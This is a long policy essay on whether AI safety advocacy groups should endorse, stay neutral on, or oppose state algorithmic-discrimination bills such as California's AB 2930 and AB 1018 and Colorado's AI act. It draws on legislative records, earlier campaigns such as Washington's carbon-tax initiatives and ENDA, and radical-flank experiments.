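An ally that is merely annoyed will usually write a critical op-ed but still send someone to the weekly strategy call. One that is about to leave will usually ask to have its name taken off the joint letter, stop returning the sponsor's calls, or ask a friendly committee chair to hold the frontier bill until the harm-based bill moves. Often the simplest way to find out is for the safety group to tell the ally's legislative director privately what stance it intends to take and ask whether the organisation would still testify for the frontier bill. "We'd be disappointed" is only a complaint, but if the director says "Our board would have to look at it again", the ally may leave, and the group should work out which legislators would go with it before saying anything in public.

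## What AI safety groups did when these bills came up

An ally's legislative director may remember what a safety group did the last time a harm-based bill came up. In California, anyone can check, because the legislature's committees publish an analysis of each bill that usually ends with a list of the organisations that wrote in to support or oppose it.

Seven organisations are worth looking for. Three of them sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The other four are the Future of Life Institute; the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes state frontier bills; Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington; and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

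The table covers three California bills and one campaign in Colorado. AB 2930 and AB 1018 were Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bills against algorithmic discrimination, and SB 7 was the unions' bill on workplace software. The California positions come from the support and opposition lists in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 7, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025). "No position found" means an organisation is on neither list. The Colorado column shows who joined an open letter asking the state to strengthen its 2024 act.

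| | AB 2930 (July 2024) | Colorado letter (December 2024) | SB 7 (July 2025) | AB 1018 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | No position found | Did not sign | No position found | No position found |
| Encode | No position found | Did not sign | No position found | No position found |
| Economic Security California Action | Endorsed | Did not sign | No position found | Endorsed |
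| Secure AI Project | No position found | Did not sign | No position found | No position found |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No position found | Did not sign | No position found | No position found |
| Future of Life Institute | No position found | Did not sign | No position found | No position found |
| Anthropic | No position found | Did not sign | No position found | No position found |

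Of the seven organisations, only Economic Security California Action, which came to AI from economic policy, registered a position on any of the three California bills, endorsing two. No group whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk is listed as supporting or opposing any of the three, although safety advocates argue about whether to endorse or disown harm-based bills.

The lists don't show everything a group did. The California Nurses Association offered to support AB 2930 if its author excluded software used on people already hired. The committee describes that request, but the association is on neither list. A safety group could also have spoken to the author in private, and a company can let a trade association oppose a bill on its behalf. The lists also don't show why a group is absent, and a group with four employees may not have read the bill.

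### AB 2930 and its unusual opponents

If an impact assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, AB 2930 required the employer or bank to stop using the software until it had reduced the risk, a requirement Colorado's act didn't have. Companies with fewer than 55 employees were exempt from the assessments, unless their software had affected more than 999 people in the previous year.

About a dozen organisations supported the bill in July 2024, including Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Greenlining Institute, which works on racial and economic justice. Most of the 26 opponents were insurers, banks, hospitals and technology companies. Bauer-Kahan had already replaced "unjustified differential treatment or impacts" with "unlawful discrimination", as Google had requested, but Google was still listed as an opponent.

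The American Civil Liberties Union's California lobbying arm and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 2930, as did Google. A safety group that also opposed the bill could have pointed to these civil-liberties groups if an ally accused it of working for industry. It could not have done so with AB 1018 a year later, because neither organisation is on that bill's opposition list.

The unions are also missing from AB 2930's support list, apart from a local of the musicians' union. The service employees, the food and commercial workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions all endorsed SB 1047 that year, but none had registered support for AB 2930 by July, so they had little reason to blame a safety group for staying neutral on it.

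One safety campaigner, PauseAI head Joep Meindertsma, was happy to see so many of that summer's AI bills clear the legislature, according to KQED. Bauer-Kahan had withdrawn AB 2930 by then, so his praise doesn't count as an endorsement of it.

### AB 1018 and the safety groups' interest in audits

Bauer-Kahan tried again in February 2025 with AB 1018, which had much stronger backing. The service employees' union and TechEquity Action sponsored it, and by September it had 57 registered supporters. It also had more than 80 opponents, including public bodies such as Los Angeles County, the University of California and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts.

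The university's health system told the legislature it expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that. The State Water Board thought the bill's definition could cover Excel workbooks. These estimates deserve some suspicion, because they came from public agencies that would have had to comply with the bill. Even so, anyone endorsing it would have had to answer objections from a public health system as well as from the Chamber of Commerce.

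The Judicial Council warned that judges might lose the software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, because its developers wouldn't bother to meet AB 1018's requirements. Even Encode, which began as a campaign against the use of such software in bail decisions, is not listed as a supporter or an opponent of the bill.

The bill also addressed who checks an AI company's work, which matters for frontier bills. As it stood in July 2025, AB 1018 required developers to hire an independent auditor, and required the same of deployers whose systems affected at least 6,000 people over three years. To support this requirement, the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a federal report that described independent audits as central to holding AI companies accountable. According to the report, auditors would need different standards for different risks, such as dangerous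 capabilities in a general-purpose model and discrimination in hiring.

The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition wanted the audits removed. It argued that auditors were too few, would charge inflated fees, and would see confidential information without a settled standard of care. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the audits for deployers and delay them for developers until 2030.

All of the Chamber's objections would also apply to audits of frontier developers, and the shortage of qualified auditors would probably be worse. SB 1047 and Illinois's frontier law both included such audits. An auditor who checks hiring software can't tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but rules on auditors' independence, liability and access to trade secrets could serve both kinds of law. Safety groups therefore had a practical reason to write to the committee about the audit section, whatever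 they thought of the rest of the bill, but the lists don't include any that did.

Amendments on 5 September narrowed the bill further by excluding generative AI systems, the category that includes chatbots. This left even less overlap with the models that frontier bills cover. A week later Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to the next year, calling the pause "not a retreat", according to Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

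When she revived AB 1018 in August 2026, it looked much like Colorado's replacement act. The impact assessments and audits were gone, and several duties applied only after a decision had gone against someone. The Orange County Business Council acknowledged "meaningful improvements" in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) but stayed opposed because the bill still created a separate state system of duties and liability. The bill missed the Senate's end-of-session deadline and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

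If a safety group had offered to support a narrower AB 1018, it would have got nearly everything it asked for and still lost. Narrowing helped SB 53 in 2025 and the No Robo Bosses Act in 2026, but AB 1018 shows that it isn't always enough.

### The unions' bills on workplace software

Economic Security California Action endorsed both of Bauer-Kahan's bills but isn't on the lists for SB 7, though many of its usual partners are. TechEquity Action and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported SB 7, and the California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters co-sponsored it. An organisation can evidently work closely with unions without endorsing every bill they sponsor.

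The labour federation also sponsored the narrower version, SB 947, which limits firing and discipline by software. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026) quoted business groups that said they understood the concern about firing people solely by algorithm, but thought the bill would still expose the smallest employers to costly lawsuits. The bill passed the Assembly by 53 to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to the Office of Senator McNerney, and Newsom signed it a year after vetoing the earlier version. Unions that safety groups ask for help with a frontier bill therefore have recent victories of their own, and they have other uses for their lobbyists.

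### Colorado's coalition wanted a stronger act

The debate over narrowing Colorado's 2024 act began soon after the governor signed it. EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024) reports that on 10 December 2024, thirteen organisations asked the legislature to strengthen the act instead. Six were based in Colorado, including the Colorado AFL-CIO, which had opposed the act that spring. The seven national groups included Consumer Reports, Consumer Federation of America and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

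The coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, proposed replacing the duty of reasonable care with an outright ban on discriminatory systems, letting individuals and local district attorneys sue, and making the small-business exemption harder to get. The coalition warned legislators that many of the provisions industry disliked were already compromises, and that if industry reopened them, the coalition would push in the other direction. It offered Capriglione's Texas bill, which Ball considered the most aggressive in the country, as a model for a broader definition of the decisions the act should cover.

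This would have made a middle position awkward for a safety group. Suppose it had told the legislature in January 2025 that it supported the notices and the right of appeal but wanted the impact assessments removed. A legislator might have thought this moderate, but the coalition wanted the assessments to cover labour law, privacy and accessibility as well, and would have seen it as giving up one of the act's main achievements.

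As Colorado's August 2025 special session opened, critics of the state's AI law organised too. The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, and 18 other organisations sent the governor and legislators a letter asking for at least a delay until August 2027, according to Complete Colorado's *Tech policy coalition urges pause, changes to Colorado AI law*. Legislators chose a shorter delay. The article doesn't name the 18 other organisations, so it's unclear from the article whether any of them was an AI safety group.

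### Whether an endorsement hurt a frontier bill

In 2024 Economic Security California Action endorsed AB 2930 while it was a sponsor of SB 1047, which is what advocates of distance warn against. If the endorsement had damaged SB 1047, we would expect the companies that fought AB 2930 to have turned against SB 1047 as well.

The large technology companies opposed both bills, but SB 1047 would have regulated some of them directly, so they had their own reasons to fight it. The Bay Area Council, which represents more than 300 companies including Google, Meta and Amazon, also opposed both, according to The Markup's *California Is Considering 30 New AI Regulations. Trump Wants None*. The other opponents of AB 2930 are more informative. Many came from outside the technology industry, which KQED describes as a difference between the two bills. Health insurers and drug makers opposed AB 2930 but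 did not go on to oppose SB 1047, even though Economic Security California Action backed both. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 didn't mention the group's endorsement of AB 2930 either.

This is a weak test, because Economic Security California Action was one of about a dozen names on AB 2930's list of supporters, and a drug company's lobbyist may never have noticed it. An organisation that sponsored the bill or spoke for it at a press conference would have run a greater risk.

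Opponents could connect the bills without a safety group's endorsement, because a European official had already done so. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, visited the legislators behind SB 1047, AB 2930 and a third bill on labelling AI-generated content. He told CalMatters that the three together would accomplish most of what the EU AI Act sets out to do, as KQED reported. Anyone who wanted to present SB 1047 as part of a European programme could have quoted him, and it would have been a weak answer to say that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wasn't on AB 2930's list of supporters.

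Two more cases involve legislators. Scott Wiener voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 15 July 2025, while he was carrying SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The vote probably drew little notice, since the committee approved AB 1018 by 11 to 2 and both no votes came from Republicans. In New York, before Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, he signed the multistate legislators' letter, whose signers included many sponsors of harm-based bills. Andreessen Horowitz's complaints about the RAISE Act didn't concern the letter, and the act became law despite them.

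Supporting a harm-based bill did not visibly hurt any of these people. But all three cases come from states where Democrats control the legislature and mostly sympathise with the aims of such bills. A Republican senator in Texas or Utah who voted for a bill like AB 1018 might have had much more trouble with a later frontier bill.

### Whether silence cost the safety groups their allies

The Future of Life Institute is on none of the three California lists and didn't sign the Colorado letter. In March 2026, it persuaded several organisations that had worked on those campaigns to sign its Pro-Human AI Declaration. One was Public Citizen, a consumer group that had endorsed AB 1018 six months earlier. The American Federation of Teachers also signed. Its California affiliate had supported both AB 1018 and SB 7, and its Colorado affiliate had signed the coalition's letter. Any resentment these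 organisations felt about the institute's silence didn't stop them from signing.

Consumer Reports and TechEquity may be absent from the declaration because of a grievance, but they could just as well have had no interest in a document about human control of AI, or not have been invited.

Unions' growing commitment to these bills is a better guide to the future than the signatures. Four of the organisations that endorsed SB 1047 in 2024 were missing from AB 2930's support list that July: the service employees, the food and commercial workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the National Organization for Women. By September 2025 all four, or their California branches, supported AB 1018, and the service employees were sponsoring it. The safety groups were silent on both bills, but their former allies cared much more about the second. If any of the four held back from helping SB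 53, that didn't stop it from becoming law that autumn.

Bauer-Kahan may be the person a safety group has most reason not to offend. She chaired the Assembly's privacy committee in 2025 and 2026. The committee had analysed SB 1047 in 2024 and later heard SB 7 and SB 947. A group that testified against her bill, AB 1018, in the spring could have had to ask her for a hearing in the summer. There is no sign that she punished anyone for opposing the bill, and many business groups did so openly. But those groups mostly wanted her committee to stop bills, so they depended less on her goodwill than a safety group that needs the committee to pass one.

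### Individual critics and other states

The open criticism of harm-based bills came from individual writers, notably Ball and Mowshowitz. Ball had also been a leading opponent of SB 1047, so his criticism isn't an example of a safety group distancing itself from these bills. Both men had more freedom to criticise than an organisation does, because a writer who annoys the labour federation loses some readers but doesn't need its lobbyist to turn up at a hearing.

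The choices groups made in California and Colorado may be a poor guide to other states. AB 1018 was before the California legislature for a year and a half, so groups had time to follow the amendments and change their positions. In Virginia, the legislature passed HB 2094, a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination, on 20 February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March. A group that waited for the final text there had 32 days to settle its position, get its board's approval and reach the governor's office.

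There are also too few cases to separate the effect of a group's stance from the other factors that decide whether a bill becomes law. For example, SB 53 became law after SB 1047 had failed, but it was also a much narrower bill. A fair comparison would require two similar states to consider the same frontier bill in the same year, with its backers endorsing a harm-based bill in one state and taking no position on it in the other. No two states have come close to meeting those conditions.

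## What other movements did when allies' demands became a liability

The AI bills are too recent to show what happens to a group years after it breaks with its allies, but older campaigns can offer some evidence. Climate advocates in Washington State asked voters for a carbon price twice, first without the labour and justice groups that wanted more from it and then with them. In Congress in 2007, supporters of a ban on firing workers for being gay had to decide whether to go ahead with a bill that left out transgender people. Researchers have also run experiments on whether a movement's extremists hurt its moderates.

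### Washington's two votes on a carbon price

In 2015 grassroots advocates drafted Washington state's Initiative 732, a tax on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The rate would have reached $25 a ton in 2018 and then risen 3.5% faster than inflation, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum*. The tax would have raised about $2 billion a year, but it would have been roughly revenue-neutral because the state would have returned the money, mainly by cutting the sales tax.

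Many groups that usually support climate policy wanted the state to spend the carbon tax revenue instead. Local branches of the League of Conservation Voters, 350.org, the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists declined to endorse the measure, citing its effect on poorer communities and the state budget, according to Audubon's *The Nation's First State-Wide Carbon Tax Was Defeated*. The Spokesman-Review's *Initiative 732* reported that labour groups lobbied against it alongside business, and that the state Democratic Party also opposed it.

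The Sierra Club (2016) responded to Washington State's carbon tax initiative with a position it called "Do Not Support", distinct from Support, Neutral and Oppose. Some members thought the initiative lacked what a fair climate policy needs, while others were working hard to pass it. The state chapter also complained that the drafters hadn't adequately included communities of colour and low-income people, and had overlooked their need for things like transit and housing (Eos' *Carbon Tax Initiative Fails in Washington State*).

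Journalists didn't preserve the distinction. The Spokesman-Review wrote that the club had "opposed" the initiative, and Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation’s First Carbon Tax* described the club as aligned with the fossil fuel industry. A safety group that takes a carefully worded position between neutrality and opposition should expect reporters to describe it as opposition.

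Initiative 732 lost by 59% to 41%. Two years later advocates tried again with Initiative 1631, written with the groups that had stayed away the first time. It would have charged a "fee" and spent the proceeds, largely on clean energy. This time environmental, labour and minority groups were on the same side, along with Governor Jay Inslee, Microsoft and Bill Gates, while oil interests spent roughly $30 million against the measure, according to Scientific American. Opponents of Initiative 732 had spent far less. Polls had suggested a close vote, but Initiative 1631 lost by about 57% to 43%.

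Scientific American blamed the 2016 defeat on divisions among environmentalists and Democrats. If those divisions had been the main problem, ending them should have gained more than two or three percentage points. But the oil money may have made the gain from unity look smaller than it was, and 2018 was a better year for Democrats, which could have made it look larger.

The best study of the two votes, *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019), doesn't separate these explanations. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups that were and weren't exposed to something, and estimated that the campaigns in Washington reduced support for a carbon tax by 20 percentage points. Voters' resistance to higher energy prices explained the opposition in an average precinct, while ideology explained 90% of the variation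 between precincts.

Anderson and colleagues also found that conservatives preferred the 2016 design and liberals the 2018 one. Washington's advocates therefore seem to have lost some conservative votes in gaining their new allies. No one can separate the coalition's effect on the vote from the design's, because the groups joined in return for the new design. The economists forecast that both versions would fail in other states too, so neither choice of partners seems a reliable way to win.

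In 2016, Audubon Washington, a bird conservation group, broke with other environmental groups and endorsed Initiative 732 after consulting its members. A month after the initiative's defeat, the group's director, Gatton (2016), wrote in *Lessons Learned from the I-732 Campaign*, a memo to partners and supporters, that the group had built important alliances and "stood apart from other environmental groups as a centrist voice". A director explaining a lost campaign to her supporters has every reason to find something good in it, but the memo still suggests that a group can gain something by disagreeing with its usual partners in public.

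Initiative 732, like a frontier bill, was a narrow measure whose drafters hoped to win support beyond the left. But the allies in Washington were arguing over the $2 billion a year it would raise, whereas a safety protocol produces no revenue to share. Voters also expected to pay the carbon tax through their energy bills, while the costs of a frontier bill fall on a few developers. And the labour and justice groups stayed away because of what Initiative 732 left out, not because its drafters had been neutral on some other bill. An AI safety group that wants to keep its allies may therefore learn more by asking what they would like in the frontier bill than by counting its own past endorsements.

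### The Employment Non-Discrimination Act of 2007

In 2007 it was legal in 31 states to fire someone for being gay. The Employment Non-Discrimination Act (ENDA) would have banned this at businesses with 15 or more employees. An earlier version would also have protected transgender workers by covering gender identity. House Democratic leaders removed that protection after weeks of negotiation because they feared it would cripple the coalition behind the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill to expand job protections to gay workers passes House*.

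In October, the Human Rights Campaign, the largest organisation in the movement, asked its members to lobby for an amendment by Representative Tammy Baldwin that would have restored gender identity to the bill. Baldwin withdrew the amendment because she didn't have the votes, People's World reported. The Human Rights Campaign then supported the narrower bill. The day before the House voted, it joined several civil-rights groups in signing the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights' open letter, *Support the Employment Non-Discrimination Act of 2007*, which urged representatives to pass the bill as it stood. Other signers included the NAACP, a large public employees' union and a large teachers' union.

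More than 300 organisations, in a coalition called United ENDA, said the House should pass the Employment Non-Discrimination Act (ENDA) only if it protected transgender workers. The Human Rights Campaign was the only major gay-rights group to endorse the bill without that protection, according to *ENDA Passes House Without Trans Protections* (2007).

On the day of the vote, the American Civil Liberties Union (2007) recommended that members of Congress support the bill, but made its own support conditional on the sponsors committing to work for an inclusive bill in the next Congress. It asked any member who objected to the narrowing to vote "present" instead of "no."

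The House passed the bill by 235 to 184. *House Passes Federal Gay Rights Bill 235-184* (2007) reported that seven Democrats voted no because the bill left out gender identity. They did so against the ACLU's advice. Defeating the bill would have required 26 members to switch from yes to no. The leaders had more reason to worry about losing Republicans. The majority included 35 of them, according to Baptist News Global, and the bill would have failed if they had all voted no. The House never voted on a version that covered gender identity, so no one can know how many of those Republican votes it would have lost.

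The Human Rights Campaign's *U.S. House Takes Historic Step by Passing the Employment Non-Discrimination Act* celebrated the first time either chamber had passed such protections. But Lincoln Daily News reported that the bill's supporters already expected a hard fight in the Senate and, if the bill passed there, a veto from President Bush. The Senate never voted on it. The Human Rights Campaign had angered most of its movement over a bill that was very unlikely to become law that year.

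The anger outlasted the bill, and six months after the House vote the United ENDA Campaign Team (2008) was still publishing appeals for an inclusive version in *Lambda Legal Supports Inclusive ENDA*. The two sides later worked for the same bill, and in 2013 the Senate passed a version that covered gender identity by 64 to 32, though the House didn't take it up. In 2014, nearly seven years after the House vote, the Human Rights Campaign's president, Chad Griffin, publicly apologised to transgender people for the organisation's treatment of them. The groups were evidently able to cooperate again long before everyone had forgiven the decision.

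A safety group that stays neutral on a discrimination bill does something much milder than the Human Rights Campaign did with ENDA. The Campaign supported that bill after Congress had removed people the Campaign claimed to represent. If a safety group stays neutral on AB 1018, the bill still covers the same job applicants. The group also never claimed to speak for them. ENDA would be a closer match if a legislature combined AI safety and discrimination rules in one bill and the safety group agreed to drop the discrimination section to gain votes.

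The case for the narrower ENDA also drew on weeks of work by House leaders to find out which members would vote for which version, and the case for distance often lacks that kind of evidence. A safety group that gives up an ally's goodwill because legislators in general might dislike harm-based bills is making a similar sacrifice with much less information.

### Experiments on a movement's extreme wing

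Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It could hurt the moderates if people judge the whole movement by its worst-behaved members, or help them by making their requests seem reasonable in comparison.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments with 1,116 and 1,656 Americans. In the first experiment, participants read about two animal-rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately. Its agenda was either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported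 it.

Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The second experiment repeated the design with climate groups, and support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

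The moderates in these experiments never criticised the radicals. Readers had just seen people throwing stones at cars, so a group that lobbied and held peaceful rallies seemed less radical by comparison. Readers identified with the group more, and those who identified with it more also supported it more. They could draw the contrast without a public denunciation, though one might strengthen it.

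The results for agendas are more relevant to AI bills, because a bill is a demand, not a method of protest. In the animal-rights experiment, support for a group was 2.53 when its agenda was radical and 4.46 when it was moderate, while support for the other group hardly changed. In the climate experiment, the moderates neither gained nor lost support when the other group demanded an end to fossil fuels within a year. This is some of the best evidence that an unpopular demand needn't damage another group in the same movement that hasn't endorsed it.

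Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, looked for the same effect outside a laboratory. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people in Britain just before the protests and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Each one-point increase in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil went with increases of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points in support for it. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

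The survey had no control group, and the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time. The measure of awareness was also unreliable, since about 60% of respondents said they had heard of an organisation that the researchers had made up. Even if the effect is real, it may not help much in passing a law. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil didn't become more supportive of climate policies, and were no more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth or sign a petition for it.

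Other experiments disagree about whether moderates benefit. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found a gain for moderates among 485 people in Britain. Among 455 people in the United States, the clearer effect was a loss of support for the radicals, and the moderates' gain wasn't statistically significant, according to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*. A much larger French experiment with 8,001 people, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit for a moderate group. It found that extreme protests reduced support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and that more extreme protests reduced it further. But two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found a backlash against the disruptive activists but not against the wider movement,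 according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment, is the most direct test of what a moderate group should say about radicals. It showed 1,407 adults a moderate climate group that either distanced itself from radicals or endorsed their actions. The radicals' presence helped the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves. This is a good argument against endorsing something unpopular, but a weaker one for denouncing it, because the experiment compared distancing with endorsement, not with silence, and the moderates in the American experiments gained without saying anything.

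These findings may not fully apply to AI bills. Most of the experiments varied what protesters did, while the supporters of AB 1018 wrote letters and testified at hearings. Unlike survey participants, legislators know the lobbyists personally and hear from businesses that would have to comply. Participants also usually read about two groups in the same movement within a few minutes, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a contrast easier to see. They also warn that opponents could weaken or reverse the benefit by convincing people that the two groups are the same. The White House tried something similar in its leaked draft order, which attributed the California and Colorado laws to a single strategy.

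### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

No group in the experiments or the two campaigns suffered because it stayed silent about someone else's unpopular demand. The Austrian moderates missed out on a benefit when they endorsed the radicals. The Human Rights Campaign and the drafters of Initiative 732 each lost allies over the contents of a measure they were promoting. What a group writes into its own bill and what it endorses seem to matter more than which groups it associates with.

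The evidence on public criticism is mixed. The Austrian result suggests that voters may like a moderate group better for it, but the organisations in United ENDA were still angry long after the House vote. Unlike survey participants, those organisations have lobbyists and will need the moderate group's help again. A group might reasonably care more about voters when campaigning for a ballot measure. But a frontier bill usually goes through a legislature, where offending a few organisations can do more harm than a small gain in public opinion can offset.

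Narrowing a proposal to win over moderates worked for ENDA in the House in 2007 but failed for Initiative 732 in Washington State in 2016. House leaders could ask each member how they would vote, whereas Initiative 732's sponsors had to guess how many conservatives would accept a revenue-neutral tax. Safety advocates in a state capital can count votes as the House leaders did, but ENDA's history suggests they should also find out whether the other chamber and the governor would support the narrower bill before they give up an ally to win those votes.

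## Choosing whether to endorse, stay neutral or oppose

On 30 September 2024, the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that some of the bill's supporters seemed to be planning revenge. He quoted Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had asked on X whether people worried about extinction from AI should join a "popular front" for an omnibus bill. This broader bill would keep SB 1047's rules and add others on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

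### The argument after the veto

Ball argued against the alliance. He conceded that it "could even work", and that public distrust of AI might make it the easiest path. But he thought safety advocates would lose what made them worth listening to. He saw them as mostly pro-science, optimistic about technology and sceptical of large state interventions, and he feared they would become "just another generic left-wing cause". He wanted them to work with other technology optimists and break SB 1047 into smaller bills, such as separate bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. He bet that "something sensible would emerge" if they put real effort into any of these.

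Although Zvi Mowshowitz had supported SB 1047, he agreed with Ball about the popular front, but he was more open to bargaining. He would accept stricter rules on deepfakes, voice clones or copyright than he thought ideal if safety advocates also got what they needed. He ruled out treating a bill's destructiveness as a reason to back it. He also told the opponents of SB 1047 that it was probably the lightest bill they would ever be offered, and that they would regret fighting it.

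Scott Alexander was more open to the left. In Astral Codex Ten he wrote that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never accept people like him as allies. Sympathetic articles in socialist magazines had changed his mind. He compared such an alliance to the one the United States made with "unsavory socialists" against the Nazis, which left American capitalism intact. He thought safety advocates should find out what Ball and the socialists were each offering and take the better deal. He doubted that Ball had much to offer, since SB 1047 had already been weakened and the big technology companies had ignored the concessions. He thought Ball had to show that a slightly weaker bill would win anyone over.

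Alexander predicted a policy victory the next year or within a couple of years after that. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, and *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) calls it the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. But SB 53 looked more like Ball's proposal than Wiblin's. It covered transparency and whistleblowers, two of the three subjects on Ball's list, and legislators removed the audit requirement.

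There were converts, despite Alexander's doubts, and Newsom was the most important. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also praised the law for relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of rigid technical requirements. Alexander was more accurate about the large companies. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to count a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta set up a political fund to fight AI regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another.

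A lighter bill came along within a year, though Mowshowitz had warned that none would. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill also kept an ally on the left, Economic Security California Action, which urged Newsom to sign it for the sake of CalCompute. SB 53's backers didn't have to make the choice between two sets of allies that Ball and Wiblin had both described.

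Ball also made a forecast about the harm-based bills. In February 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, he listed ten states considering laws like Colorado's and predicted that "within a year or two" AI would be the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history. There is no agreed way to measure that, but several of the bills he feared did badly. Texas passed a much weaker act, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill, California's AB 1018 died, and Colorado cut back its own law. Ball could fairly say that warnings like his helped. But in California and Colorado, at least, lawmakers backed down without visible help from safety groups, so a group should not assume that its own opposition would have added much.

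### What happened to the popular front

No state passed Wiblin's omnibus bill. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities protesting against data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence. The closest thing to a broad coalition was the alliance against federal preemption, which Leicht argues in *The Flood* later restricted what safety groups could do.

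Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, Trahan and Obernolte's June 2026 draft, which paired preemption with stronger federal rules for frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation rejected it and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements emphasized preemption and left out the draft's safety provisions, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the group had tied itself to child-safety campaigners, unions and populists who would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules. A legislator with new ideas about frontier AI might conclude that voicing them would prompt an attack advertisement.

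Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he infers the group's motives from its behaviour. Safety advocates also had their own reason to dislike a draft that threatened every state frontier law, and refusing an early deal may have worked in their favour, since Trahan later proposed letting states keep stricter laws. Still, Leicht identifies a risk that Alexander's advice to take the better deal leaves out, which is that an ally who helps with one bill may expect a say over the next one.

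Leicht proposes having several safety organisations with different partners, so that one can talk to unions while another talks to free-market Republicans. The main counterargument, which he reports fairly, is that Democrats will probably drive technology regulation and no Democrat can build a majority against labour and child-safety groups, so dividing effort among different partners wastes it. That is a good reason for some safety groups to stay close to labour, but it doesn't show that all of them should, particularly in states where Republicans control the legislature.

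### Endorsing the bill

A group that endorses an ally's bill can later ask for a favour in return, which matters more now that preemption proposals in Congress target frontier laws. Endorsement may also bring in people who have never thought about catastrophic risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that people's present worries don't mean they "don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues for coalitions based on shared positions, such as opposition to concentrated power, even when the partners hold them for different reasons.

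Endorsing a bill lends the group's authority to everything in it. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht describes how AI policy groups spent months talking about winning an "AI race" with China to interest the Trump administration. The administration then used the same language to justify large exports of AI chips to the Middle East, which most of those groups opposed. Leicht warns against overstating the groups' influence, but endorsing a state bill carries a similar risk. If a safety group endorses a bill on hiring software, the sponsor can tell colleagues that AI experts support it, even if the group's staff know nothing about employment law.

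If the group endorses only the bill's notice and human review provisions, the sponsor will have less to quote. The ally will also value the endorsement less, but that is a fair trade if the group has doubts about the rest of the bill.

Endorsement makes most sense when the group thinks the bill is good in itself and the ally has asked for help and offers something definite in return, such as testimony for the frontier bill on a set date. It makes less sense in a state where the chamber of commerce could sink the frontier bill but currently has no interest in it. The group should reconsider if the ally thanks it warmly and then sends nobody to the frontier bill's hearing. It should also reconsider if staff of undecided legislators start asking about the endorsement when the group wants to discuss safety protocols.

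### Staying neutral

Neutrality suits a group that has nothing useful to say about a bill. Studying whether AI models can help build biological weapons doesn't teach someone how a 30-person landscaping firm should explain a rejection to a job applicant. In the campaigns and experiments described earlier, staying silent about someone else's unpopular demand did not visibly harm any group.

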